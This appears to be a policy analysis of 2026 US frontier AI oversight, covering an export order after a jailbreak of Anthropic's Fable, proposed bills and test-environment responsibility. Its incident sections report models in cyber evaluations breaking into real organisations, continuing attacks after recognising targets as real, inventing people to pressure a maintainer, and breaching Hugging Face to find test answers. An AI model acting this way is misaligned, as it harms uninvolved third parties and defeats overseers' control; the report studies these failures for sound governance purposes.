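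The trouble began with Fable's safeguards, which the government said a trusted partner had bypassed with a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that "other publicly-available models" had similar weaknesses. This was only a partial answer, because a similar jailbreak on a weaker model releases less dangerous abilities. Without a published technical report, outsiders can't tell whether those other models could do what Mythos could.

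On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering both models. The order required Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, probably because it had no quick way to check its users' citizenship.

Press accounts don't identify the regulation behind the order. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, which cites Reuters. The department had therefore required one. The ban on foreign staff also fits export control law, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

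The order ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). The letter did not restore access to Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By De Mooy's count, the shutdown lasted 19 days.

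In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The word "approve" was awkward because the administration had disclaimed preclearance in its own order four weeks earlier, but the approval and the order don't conflict legally if the department's authority came from export law.

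OpenAI faced milder restrictions in the same weeks. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations were approved, based on unpublished criteria.

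The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the events of June, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. It is harder to judge whether the confidential framework itself works like a licence.

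### A failed safeguard and a control on exports

Amazon's reported finding was about safety. It showed that a deployment control, or a refusal trained into the model, had failed. The government responded with a law written mainly to keep technology from leaving the country, which is closer to weight security, so the law doesn't fit the finding very well.

In the rough formula for yearly risk, H(1 − f) + pH, a jailbreak lowers f, the share of harm that safeguards prevent. With the earlier invented figures of H = 100 and a 5% chance of theft (p), a fall in f from 99% to 50% would raise the hosted service's risk from 1 to 50. The risk from theft would stay at 5, because a thief could always have removed Fable's guardrails and got something like Mythos. So the finding was a strong reason to repair or restrict the service, but almost no new reason to guard the weights more closely. The reason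 to guard them was what Mythos could do, which Anthropic and its partners knew before June.

In practice, the order worked as a very blunt deployment control, because nobody could exploit the jailbreak while both models were offline. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the nationality rule exactly, an American criminal could still have used the same prompt. The ban on foreign employees may have slightly reduced the risk of insider theft, but it may also have kept some of the people best able to fix the problem away from the model.

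It was reasonable for Mythos to come back before Fable, even though it has fewer guardrails. The safety of Mythos among a few vetted partners depends mostly on who they are and how well they protect their accounts. Fable's safety among the general public depends on its guardrails, which someone had just bypassed.

The reported terms include neither a security level for the weights nor a published test showing that the jailbreak had stopped working. Officials may have checked both in private. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says only that the department reviewed national security concerns. The public therefore knows that a safety finding led to a security measure, but not whether anyone resolved the finding or examined the security of the weights.

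The government can defend its use of an export order. No federal statute let Commerce order a company to fix a filter and prove that it worked, so officials who feared mass hacking had to use a power they already had. An export order also takes effect quickly, which matters if a jailbreak may spread. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a passage predicting that the courts would ultimately decide the dispute. Instead, it ended with a letter that did not clarify the limits of the export power for future developers.

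### Who could stop a release under the bills

Most of the federal proposals would replace such improvisation with a defined power to stop a model, but they differ on who should hold it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Like California's law, it is based on a framework that the developer writes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to publish and follow this framework, which must cover both how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it secures non-public weights. The framework would also govern decisions to use a model internally, so the duties would start before a public launch. Theft of the weights would count as a "critical safety incident" whether or not anyone had been hurt, a point on which California's definition is less clear.

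Outside review gets stricter with the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those that have spent at least $10 billion must also hire an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, judges whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It assesses the framework as a whole, so it would look at capability tests and weight security together. It may subcontract specialised parts of the work but remains fully responsible for the result.

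If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.

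Under those rules, Anthropic would normally have received notice in the Fable case and a chance to fix the jailbreak first. Commerce would have had to explain in writing how the jailbreak could contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It is unclear how much Anthropic's point about other models would have mattered. The bill's definition of a risk from weapons assistance covers only help that "is not publicly available", but its exception for public information applies only if people can get that information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the same broad kind).

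The bill also makes these emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop agencies from issuing contradictory orders on those grounds. But it might not prevent a repeat of June, because Commerce could describe an export order as ordinary national security policy.

In an earlier draft from June, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers and received accident reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The later draft gives these jobs to a new under secretary at Commerce, so the government's own testers wouldn't also license private competitors and judge their work. However, the Secretary of Commerce would both appoint the under secretary and issue the emergency orders.

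On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a different department the power to stop a model. Covered companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The bill was topical because OpenAI had disclosed a breach of Hugging Face two days earlier, but that breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

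The proposals compare with the powers the government used in 2026 as follows:

| | Who reviews safety | Who reviews weight security | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA, for hacking ability only | Nobody | Nobody, under the order itself |
| June export-control order | Commerce, after a partner's finding | Not disclosed | Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The same auditors and verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce |
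| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security receives incident reports | No reviewer reported | Homeland Security |

If Congress passed both bills as introduced, Homeland Security's power would conflict with the rule that only Commerce can issue such orders. Lawyers could probably reconcile the bills by giving each department different grounds for acting, but Larch's developer would have to work out during an emergency which grounds applied.

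Neither bill is likely to become law unchanged. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would have blocked new state requirements on the same subjects. Trahan's 19 November outline would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not released the full text, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety laws but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

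### One hazard scale for every safeguard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, proposes that several government bodies first work together to define a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. These bodies include the national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. Independent examiners working inside the companies would then verify the safeguards, much as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants.

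This would address a weakness in the existing arrangements, under which a finding about capability doesn't automatically change how anyone protects the weights. If the agencies placed Larch at a level on the scale, its developer would know at once what standards its deployment controls and data centre had to meet. Each agency would still contribute its own expertise, but it would do so when the scale was being written, before there was a particular model to argue about.

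How well this division worked would depend partly on whether the agencies rated a model with its guardrails on or off. If they had rated Fable with its guardrails on, it might have received a low hazard level and weak protection for its weights, even though anyone who stole the weights could have turned it back into something like Mythos. The agencies should therefore base weight security on the hazard level of the model without guardrails.

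Another question is how to combine levels for different dangers. Larch might be at a high level for hacking and a low one for biology. Its filters could reasonably be strict about hacking and relaxed about biology, but it has only one set of weights, which needs enough protection for the worst thing a thief could do with it. A single overall number would make the developer over-filter harmless biology questions, while an average would leave the weights too exposed. It would be better to assign a level to each danger and base the security of the weights on the highest.

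### How the United States divides pathogen oversight

The proposal borrows partly from biosafety levels. The rules for dangerous pathogens are a useful comparison because they have separated safety from security for decades. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, that describes four levels of containment, from an open bench to sealed rooms where staff wear pressurised suits. The aim is mainly to prevent accidental infections. The manual is guidance, but funders and institutions often require laboratories to follow it.

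The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which has binding rules for several dozen pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or farming, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register before it can possess any of them. The FBI screens the people who will have access, inspectors visit the laboratory, and the laboratory must report thefts, losses and accidental releases.

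The safety and security systems overlap, because the programme also requires registered laboratories to have a biosafety plan and directs them to the manual when they write it. Every laboratory gets broad advice, while compulsory inspections cover both safety and security for a short list of the most dangerous materials. An equivalent for AI would leave most models to voluntary standards and have one team examine the capabilities, deployment controls and weight security of the few above a threshold.

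The list is public, but the law protects details of how particular laboratories secure their stocks. De Mooy recommends a similar arrangement for AI. The existing one has been in place for more than twenty years without obviously helping terrorists.

An accident in 2014 shows the danger of letting one finding remove the other controls. Staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax samples, believed they had killed the bacteria, and sent the samples to other CDC laboratories with less containment. The treatment did not reliably kill the bacteria, and dozens of employees were potentially exposed. If the NSA's benchmark wrongly put Larch below the threshold, Larch could likewise lose every protection that depended on the designation.

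The accident also happened at the CDC, which helps run the programme and has dangerous pathogens of its own. The government has handled this conflict of interest partly by having the Department of Agriculture inspect the CDC's laboratories. This is a practical advantage of having two agencies over a single regulator.

A laboratory can usually identify a pathogen by species and look it up on the list, whereas testers have to measure what Larch can do, and the answer may change when someone gives it new tools. A stolen pathogen can multiply, much as a stolen file can be copied, but growing and handling it takes skill and equipment, and it can't be sent over a network. These differences make a fixed list less suitable for AI. They also strengthen the case for joint review, because a new finding about capability can change within days how much security a model needs.

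### Separate reviewers or one

People who prefer separate reviewers can point first to expertise, though this supports using separate specialists more than making separate decisions. The NSA knows how foreign agencies break into networks, and CAISSI's staff know how to design capability tests. Few people can do both jobs well, and a body with a $10 million budget can't hire many of them. The FRONTIER Act allows its verifiers to subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the conclusion, which provides most of the benefit of dividing the review.

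A stronger reason to divide review is that the two kinds need different levels of secrecy. Much of the review of weight security has to be closed because it relies on intelligence about attackers and on details that would help someone steal the weights. Safety evaluation benefits from publication, because other researchers can find mistakes in it. An intelligence agency in charge of both may keep safety evaluation secret too. CAISI's public reports ended soon after the NSA received its role, which is at least consistent with that concern. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

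A single body could still publish its safety findings and keep its security findings secret, as the pathogen rules suggest. Separation also has a drawback, because if the security reviewer can't tell the safety reviewer anything, the safety reviewer has to assume that the weights are protected. The agencies could avoid much of this problem by sharing only their conclusions, which are usually less sensitive than the evidence for them. For example, the NSA could tell whoever inspects Larch's data centre that the model needs protection from the most capable states, without describing any test questions.

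Separate reviewers may also be more independent. The NSA is part of the Pentagon. According to Mint, the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic in January 2026 after the company refused to let it use the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A developer might reasonably worry about being reviewed only by part of a department it is suing. An intelligence agency may also want to use the hacking abilities it is supposed to assess.

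Dividing review between two agencies adds only limited independence if both answer to the same president. CAISI is formally separate from the NSA, but that doesn't help much if its staff report to the White House, can't publish and have no permanent director. A reviewer's independence probably depends more on secure funding, a fixed term for its head and a right to publish than on the number of agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that the country shouldn't rely on faith in institutions when it could have verifiable evidence.

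The best argument for a single reviewer is that divided reviewers leave gaps. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA judges hacking ability and CAISSI runs its own tests, but nobody has to check whether the developer's security is good enough for the capabilities they find. Merging the agencies wouldn't automatically solve this. A single body told to measure only hacking would miss biological risks, just as the NSA's benchmark does. But Congress would at least know whom to ask about the omission.

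Contradictory orders are a practical worry, because two agencies could each give a sensible instruction that makes the other's impossible to follow. Suppose Larch leaves its test network and copies itself to a rented server. A security agency might order the company to destroy every copy quickly. Safety investigators would want the weights and the test environment kept intact to find out what happened, and the October guidance advises companies to preserve both as far as an investigation requires.

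The last argument for one body is accountability. A developer that has lost its product, or a hospital that has lost a service it relied on, needs to know who made the decision, on what grounds and how to challenge it. De Mooy asks for written reasons, a way to get restrictions lifted and an appeal to another authority. These are hard to provide when one agency supplies a classified finding, another issues the order and the White House negotiates an end to it. But if a single powerful reviewer makes a mistake, there may be nobody else in government to correct it. An appeal to the courts helps, but it is slow, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

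On balance, the arguments favour having separate specialists assess capability and security and report to one official, who receives both sets of findings before deciding anything. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this for the largest developers, and so does the Select Agent Program. The executive order leaves the two kinds of finding in different places, if anyone makes the security finding at all. A cheap improvement that needs no new agency would be to require the NSA to state which class of attacker each covered model needs protection from, and to require someone in government to confirm that the developer and every partner holding a copy can provide that protection.

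## Who is responsible for the test environment

Reviewers have to run Larch to judge it, and running it safely is itself a security job. A model's test environment is the set of computers, network connections and permissions it has during an evaluation. Between April and July 2026, models under evaluation attacked real organisations that had no part in the tests. A contractor ran some of the environments, a government body ran another, and OpenAI ran its own, so the incidents show fairly well how different arrangements fail.

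### Why a test can be more dangerous than the product

A tester who wants to know what Larch can do has to remove some of its safeguards. In the tests covered by Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what these models did.

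OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large the difference can be. After its own incident in July, the company measured how readily a model would compromise the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Both findings come from companies with a reason to present their products as safe, but removing the safeguards very likely makes some difference.

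Hacking tests also need realistic tools, and sometimes a network connection, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for frontier developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a test without controlled internet access can miss what attackers could do after release. But in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping models off the internet during testing a matter of "basic control measures". The two positions are partly compatible, since a tester can often allow the few connections a test needs and block the rest.

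### Five decisions to assign

Somebody has to make at least five decisions about a test environment:

- **Network access:** whether the model can reach the internet, and which parts of it. The tester usually configures the connection, but the developer could insist on approving it, and a cloud host could block traffic whatever the other two intended.
- **Permissions:** which tools and accounts the model gets, and which safeguards stay on. The developer normally controls the safeguards because they are its own software, while the tester chooses the tools.
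- **Monitoring:** who watches the test as it runs and who reads the transcripts afterwards. The tester is better placed for the first job, but either could do the second.
- **Authority to stop:** who can halt a run without asking anyone, and who can approve restarting it. This could be a researcher, a security officer or someone at the other company.
- **Duty to notify:** who tells the affected organisations, the authorities and the public. Both the tester and the developer could do this, so each may assume that the other has.

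### One contractor and four developers

Irregular ran the environments in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems. The models were supposed to attack invented companies inside a closed simulation. According to Irregular, the models had internet access by accident, and one invented company shared its name with a real web domain.

Anthropic found the fault. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.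 In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of them. Irregular adds that the trouble usually started hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary security software flags most of what happens in a hacking test because the model is supposed to attack something. This explains why the monitoring failed but doesn't excuse it. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec, quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, said it seemed like a problem to solve before offering the service.

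The public learned about the four developers at different times:

| Developer | Reported targets | When the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July | The company's own announcement |
| OpenAI | One website | By early August | The company acknowledged it |
| Meta | One company | 6 August | A press report, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September | A press report, which Google confirmed |

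Adding up the targets would overcount them, because models from several developers attacked the same domain. Irregular hasn't published a total. In August it declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's case was not yet public at that point.

Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) only after Mann had reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. An unnamed source told Mann that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. The News reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating.

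Google had known about the incidents since late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the incidents did not require public disclosure because the model had done no damage. Google also says its model stopped in all three cases. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew. These are Google's own statements, and the reports cite no outside check of the transcripts.

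*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents are about supplier management rather than model capability, because they came from one badly configured test environment and not from four developers each losing control of a model. This is mostly right, but it leaves out how differently the models behaved. Anthropic's older Opus 4.7 kept attacking after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, while a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The models could reach real companies because of Irregular's environment, but the developers' training partly explains how far they went. Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents.

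It is still not entirely clear what went wrong between the companies. Anthropic describes both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. They may have failed to agree on the set-up, with Irregular thinking that Anthropic wanted the network open, or they may have agreed to close it and Irregular failed to do so. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, published in November, reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure for staff not setting up the isolation controls as intended. That suggests that Irregular was mainly responsible. But Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, presumably in part because of its customers' release schedules.

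Outsiders have confirmed very little of this. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that nothing in Irregular's August account was "falsifiable by an outside reader", noting that it gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes. Irregular says it took steps to notify those affected, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes it saying much the same in September. But Irregular hasn't published enough detail for anyone to check. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review, including access to all the transcripts, with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

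Irregular disabled the affected test and promised more manual review. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had also cut off all internet access until it had a new way to contain the models. Anthropic promised more monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

### A government tester with the internet switched on

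The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test environment and deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers for these runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

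AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to warn the users the agent had contacted.

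Responsibility was unusually clear, because AISI had opened the network, run the test, found the problem and stopped it. It also criticised its own decisions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution.

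AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access each time. It is also introducing checks that each exercise can be solved as intended, and live monitoring that can block actions.

Outside confirmation is better here than for Irregular, but still partial. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The count of 19 and the finding that no harm resulted are AISI's own, published while it was still settling the scope of an independent review with METR. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for publicly available models, because those run with safeguards on.

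### OpenAI's own test and Hugging Face

In the July incident, OpenAI was both developer and tester. The Record describes the incident as separate from the Irregular cases, although the Irish Times connects Irregular with it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the models from the internet while it tested their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models reached the internet anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

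Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and later said that the models had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying.

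OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed testing, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI held all the responsibility for the test, but the leaders handling the outage, who could have stopped it, did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

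OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

During the safety test, the agents also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for internal systems. If Larch's developer ran a similar test on a network connected to the machines that store Larch's weights, the test could put those weights at risk.

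Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent groups, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to METR's statement of scope, reproduced in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and METR took no payment. Outsiders have therefore examined how the agents behaved during the attack, but the explanation of why staff missed the warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

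OpenAI paused some training and wrote clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have helped on 27 June, because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure.

### What laws, contracts and standards require

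The frontier AI laws place their duties on developers, so a contractor such as Irregular is bound mainly by its contracts with customers and by general law, including laws against unauthorised access to computers. The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to any test. In August, The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether law enforcement had contacted them or whether any victim was considering legal action, and none answered.

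US state officials have focused on the developer, OpenAI, in the Hugging Face case. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked it to preserve documents. California sued in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this allegation in court, but a judgment could eventually give some guidance on how carefully a developer has to contain its tests.

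Developers may find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted such behaviour. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. The argument will be particularly weak for a tester that leaves a network open after the summer of 2026.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through the choices people made about a system. According to The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, these choices include its objectives, training, permissions and instructions, and how well someone looked after it once it was running. Courts don't have to follow his proposal, but in the Irregular cases it would divide responsibility between the contractor that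 configured the network and the developers that trained the models.

The public accounts from Anthropic and Irregular don't describe any contract term about who controlled the network. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing on it with the customer, which suggests that the earlier process could leave the set-up unclear.

Testing standards are also incomplete. The practices that US agencies published in October are voluntary. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Irregular has promised a white paper on running hacking tests securely, but gave no publication date when it announced the plan. Written guidance may not be enough, since AISI's July exercise went wrong even though its guidelines already recommended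 fitting the isolation to the design of each test.

### Three ways to divide the duties

If the developer were responsible for everything, a company that finds an unknown AI agent in its database would have one organisation to call. The developer also usually knows the model best. For example, Anthropic found the fault that Irregular had missed for about three months. But a developer can only fairly answer for a network it controls. If AISI needed Anthropic's approval to set up a test of Anthropic's model, AISI would lose some of the independence that makes its results valuable. Control is also not always enough, since OpenAI controlled everything in the Hugging Face case and its staff still let the test continue.

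OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are a variation on this arrangement. Researchers from these groups will examine models using some of OpenAI's internal systems, so OpenAI can remain responsible for the environment while the outsiders judge the models independently. This avoids misunderstandings with a contractor about the network, but leaves the outsiders dependent on the developer for access. METR's earlier review shows how much a developer can exclude from the scope.

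The second option is to make the tester responsible for its environment, based on the dri.es essay's principle that responsibility should follow control. This works well for AISI, which made the important decisions and could act on them within an hour, but less well for Irregular. Irregular configured the network and chose the unlucky company name, but Anthropic supplied the model without its usual safeguards and told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. Neither company had properly checked whether it did. If only the contractor were blamed, the developer would have even less reason to check.

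A contractor may also be slow to warn the public about its customers. Irregular wrote that it timed its August account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But it had told Google about the breaches in late July, and Google said nothing publicly until 18 September.

Under the third option, the developer and the tester sign a written division of duties before the test, assigning each of the five decisions to a named person. This is the most direct remedy for a misunderstanding like the one Anthropic describes, because somebody would have had to write down whether the network was open. It would have helped AISI less, since its decision to allow internet access was already explicit but had become outdated. OpenAI had no second organisation to sign with, though its new rules on stopping and restarting tests serve much the same purpose between its own teams. A private agreement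 shouldn't limit the rights of victims, who never signed it and may not know it exists.

The written division is the best of the three, provided the two sides check that it matches reality. Before Larch's first run, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment, and repeat the attempt after every change to the set-up. Either company should be able to stop the test alone, but both should have to agree to restart it. Whoever discovers a break-in should warn the victim within a fixed time, and the developer should have to confirm that the warning arrived. The agreement should expire when a more capable model replaces Larch, so nobody keeps an internet connection open because it was safe enough for Larch.

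## Writing a safety case before the security requirements are known

Deciding which attackers Larch's data centre must withstand, and then building the defences, could take years, and the evaluators may want to write the safety case long before then. They could write a conditional safety case, which claims that Larch is safe enough if its surroundings meet certain conditions. One condition might be that the chance of theft is at most 2% a year. The people who later set the security requirements would then know which conditions the safety case depends on.

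The argument that this can work has four premises:

1. The evaluators can separate claims about the model from claims about its environment.
2. They can write each claim about the environment as a condition that someone can check, without saying how anyone will meet it.
3. The conditions do not change with the evaluation's results.
4. Whoever later sets the security requirements must either meet the conditions or reopen the safety case.

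If all of this is true, the evaluators lose nothing by writing the safety case before the security requirements are known. Engineers of aircraft, cars and secure computer products have faced much the same problem, and their methods support some parts of the argument better than others.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists call the basic method assume–guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract, which states what engineers assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a small numerical example in which component A's contract assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice the input. Component B's contract also assumes an input below 20, but guarantees an output below the input plus 15.

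Suppose that A feeds B and that A's input is below 10. A's output is then below 20, which meets the condition in B's contract, so the engineers know that B's output is below 35 without looking inside either component. If A's input were 15, A could send B a value of 25 without breaking A's contract, and the engineers could no longer conclude anything about B's output. In a conditional safety case, the data centre corresponds to A and Larch corresponds to B.

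The reasoning becomes riskier when two components depend on each other. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) considers certifying an aircraft's engine controller and thrust reverser, each using assumptions about the other, and warns that such reasoning is circular and potentially unsound. Similarly, Larch's evaluators might assume that the network keeps it from reaching the outside world, while the security team designs the network around the evaluators' finding that Larch is poor at hacking. If the tests missed part of Larch's hacking ability, both teams are wrong, and neither might find the mistake by checking its own document. Rushby cites a rule, backed by a computer-checked proof, that makes one form of circular argument sound. But the rule needs guarantees in exact logical terms, and nobody can yet describe a frontier model's behaviour that way.

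When Rushby wrote, regulators certified each aeroplane as a whole. Manufacturers wanted to certify a piece of software once and reuse it, and he asked whether that could be safe. His main counterexample is Concorde's tyres. Normally, the tyres affect the aircraft through the load they carry and the heat they give off. But a disintegrating tyre can also puncture a fuel tank in the wing, and engineers would not find that danger by studying only the normal interactions. He concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

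He thinks it could work for the narrower purpose of certifying several programs that share a computer in a known aircraft. The first requirement is partitioning, which prevents a faulty program from accessing another program's memory, using up its computing time or blocking its messages. Something outside the programs has to enforce this, because a failed program may not respect its limits.

The contracts also have to cover failure. A thrust reverser that normally uses data from the engine controller needs a safe response if the data stops or becomes corrupt. Rushby would rank guarantees by level, with normal operation at level 0 and degraded operation at higher levels. Engineers would then have to show that a fault in one component can't cause a worse fault in another. Similarly, Larch's developer could write a second, weaker promise that applies if the theft condition fails.

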